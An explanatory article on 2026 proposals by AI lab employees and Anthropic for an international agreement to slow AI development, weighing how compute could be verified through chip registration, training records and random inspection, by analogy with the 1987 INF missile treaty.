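In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They wrote in their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. They wanted governments to be able to slow AI down, a more modest request than an immediate pause. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording, so its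 employees risked less by signing than they would have by defying the company.

Anthropic had made a similar call in June, citing treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. Scientific American reported the company's view that every leading lab would have to take part and would need a credible way to show it had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the call was sincere and said he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

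Limits on missiles are easier to verify than limits on AI. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each posted inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. A missile has to leave its factory on a truck or a train, whereas someone could copy an AI model onto a few hard drives.

Chips are easier to track, because only a few factories make the most advanced ones and large data centers use enormous amounts of electricity. Governments could begin by registering the chips. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they were training. Developers would show inspectors how they had trained each model, and inspectors would rerun parts of the training to check that the results matched the saved records. Inspectors could examine a sample of the chips. If a secret project used 1% of the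 registered chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of the project's chips about 95% of the time.

Inspectors who sampled registered chips would miss an unregistered data center. They would also have more trouble enforcing a limit on recursive self-improvement than one on training runs, because they would need to know whether AI agents were writing software for a bank or designing the next model. Embedded evaluators could question the staff and read their plans, but China and the United States would each have to let in evaluators whom the other trusted.

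An agreement could survive some uncertainty, because each side in an assurance game does better to hold back as long as it thinks its rival is unlikely enough to build. Inspections would have to keep both sides that confident throughout the agreement. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty lasted three decades, until the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.
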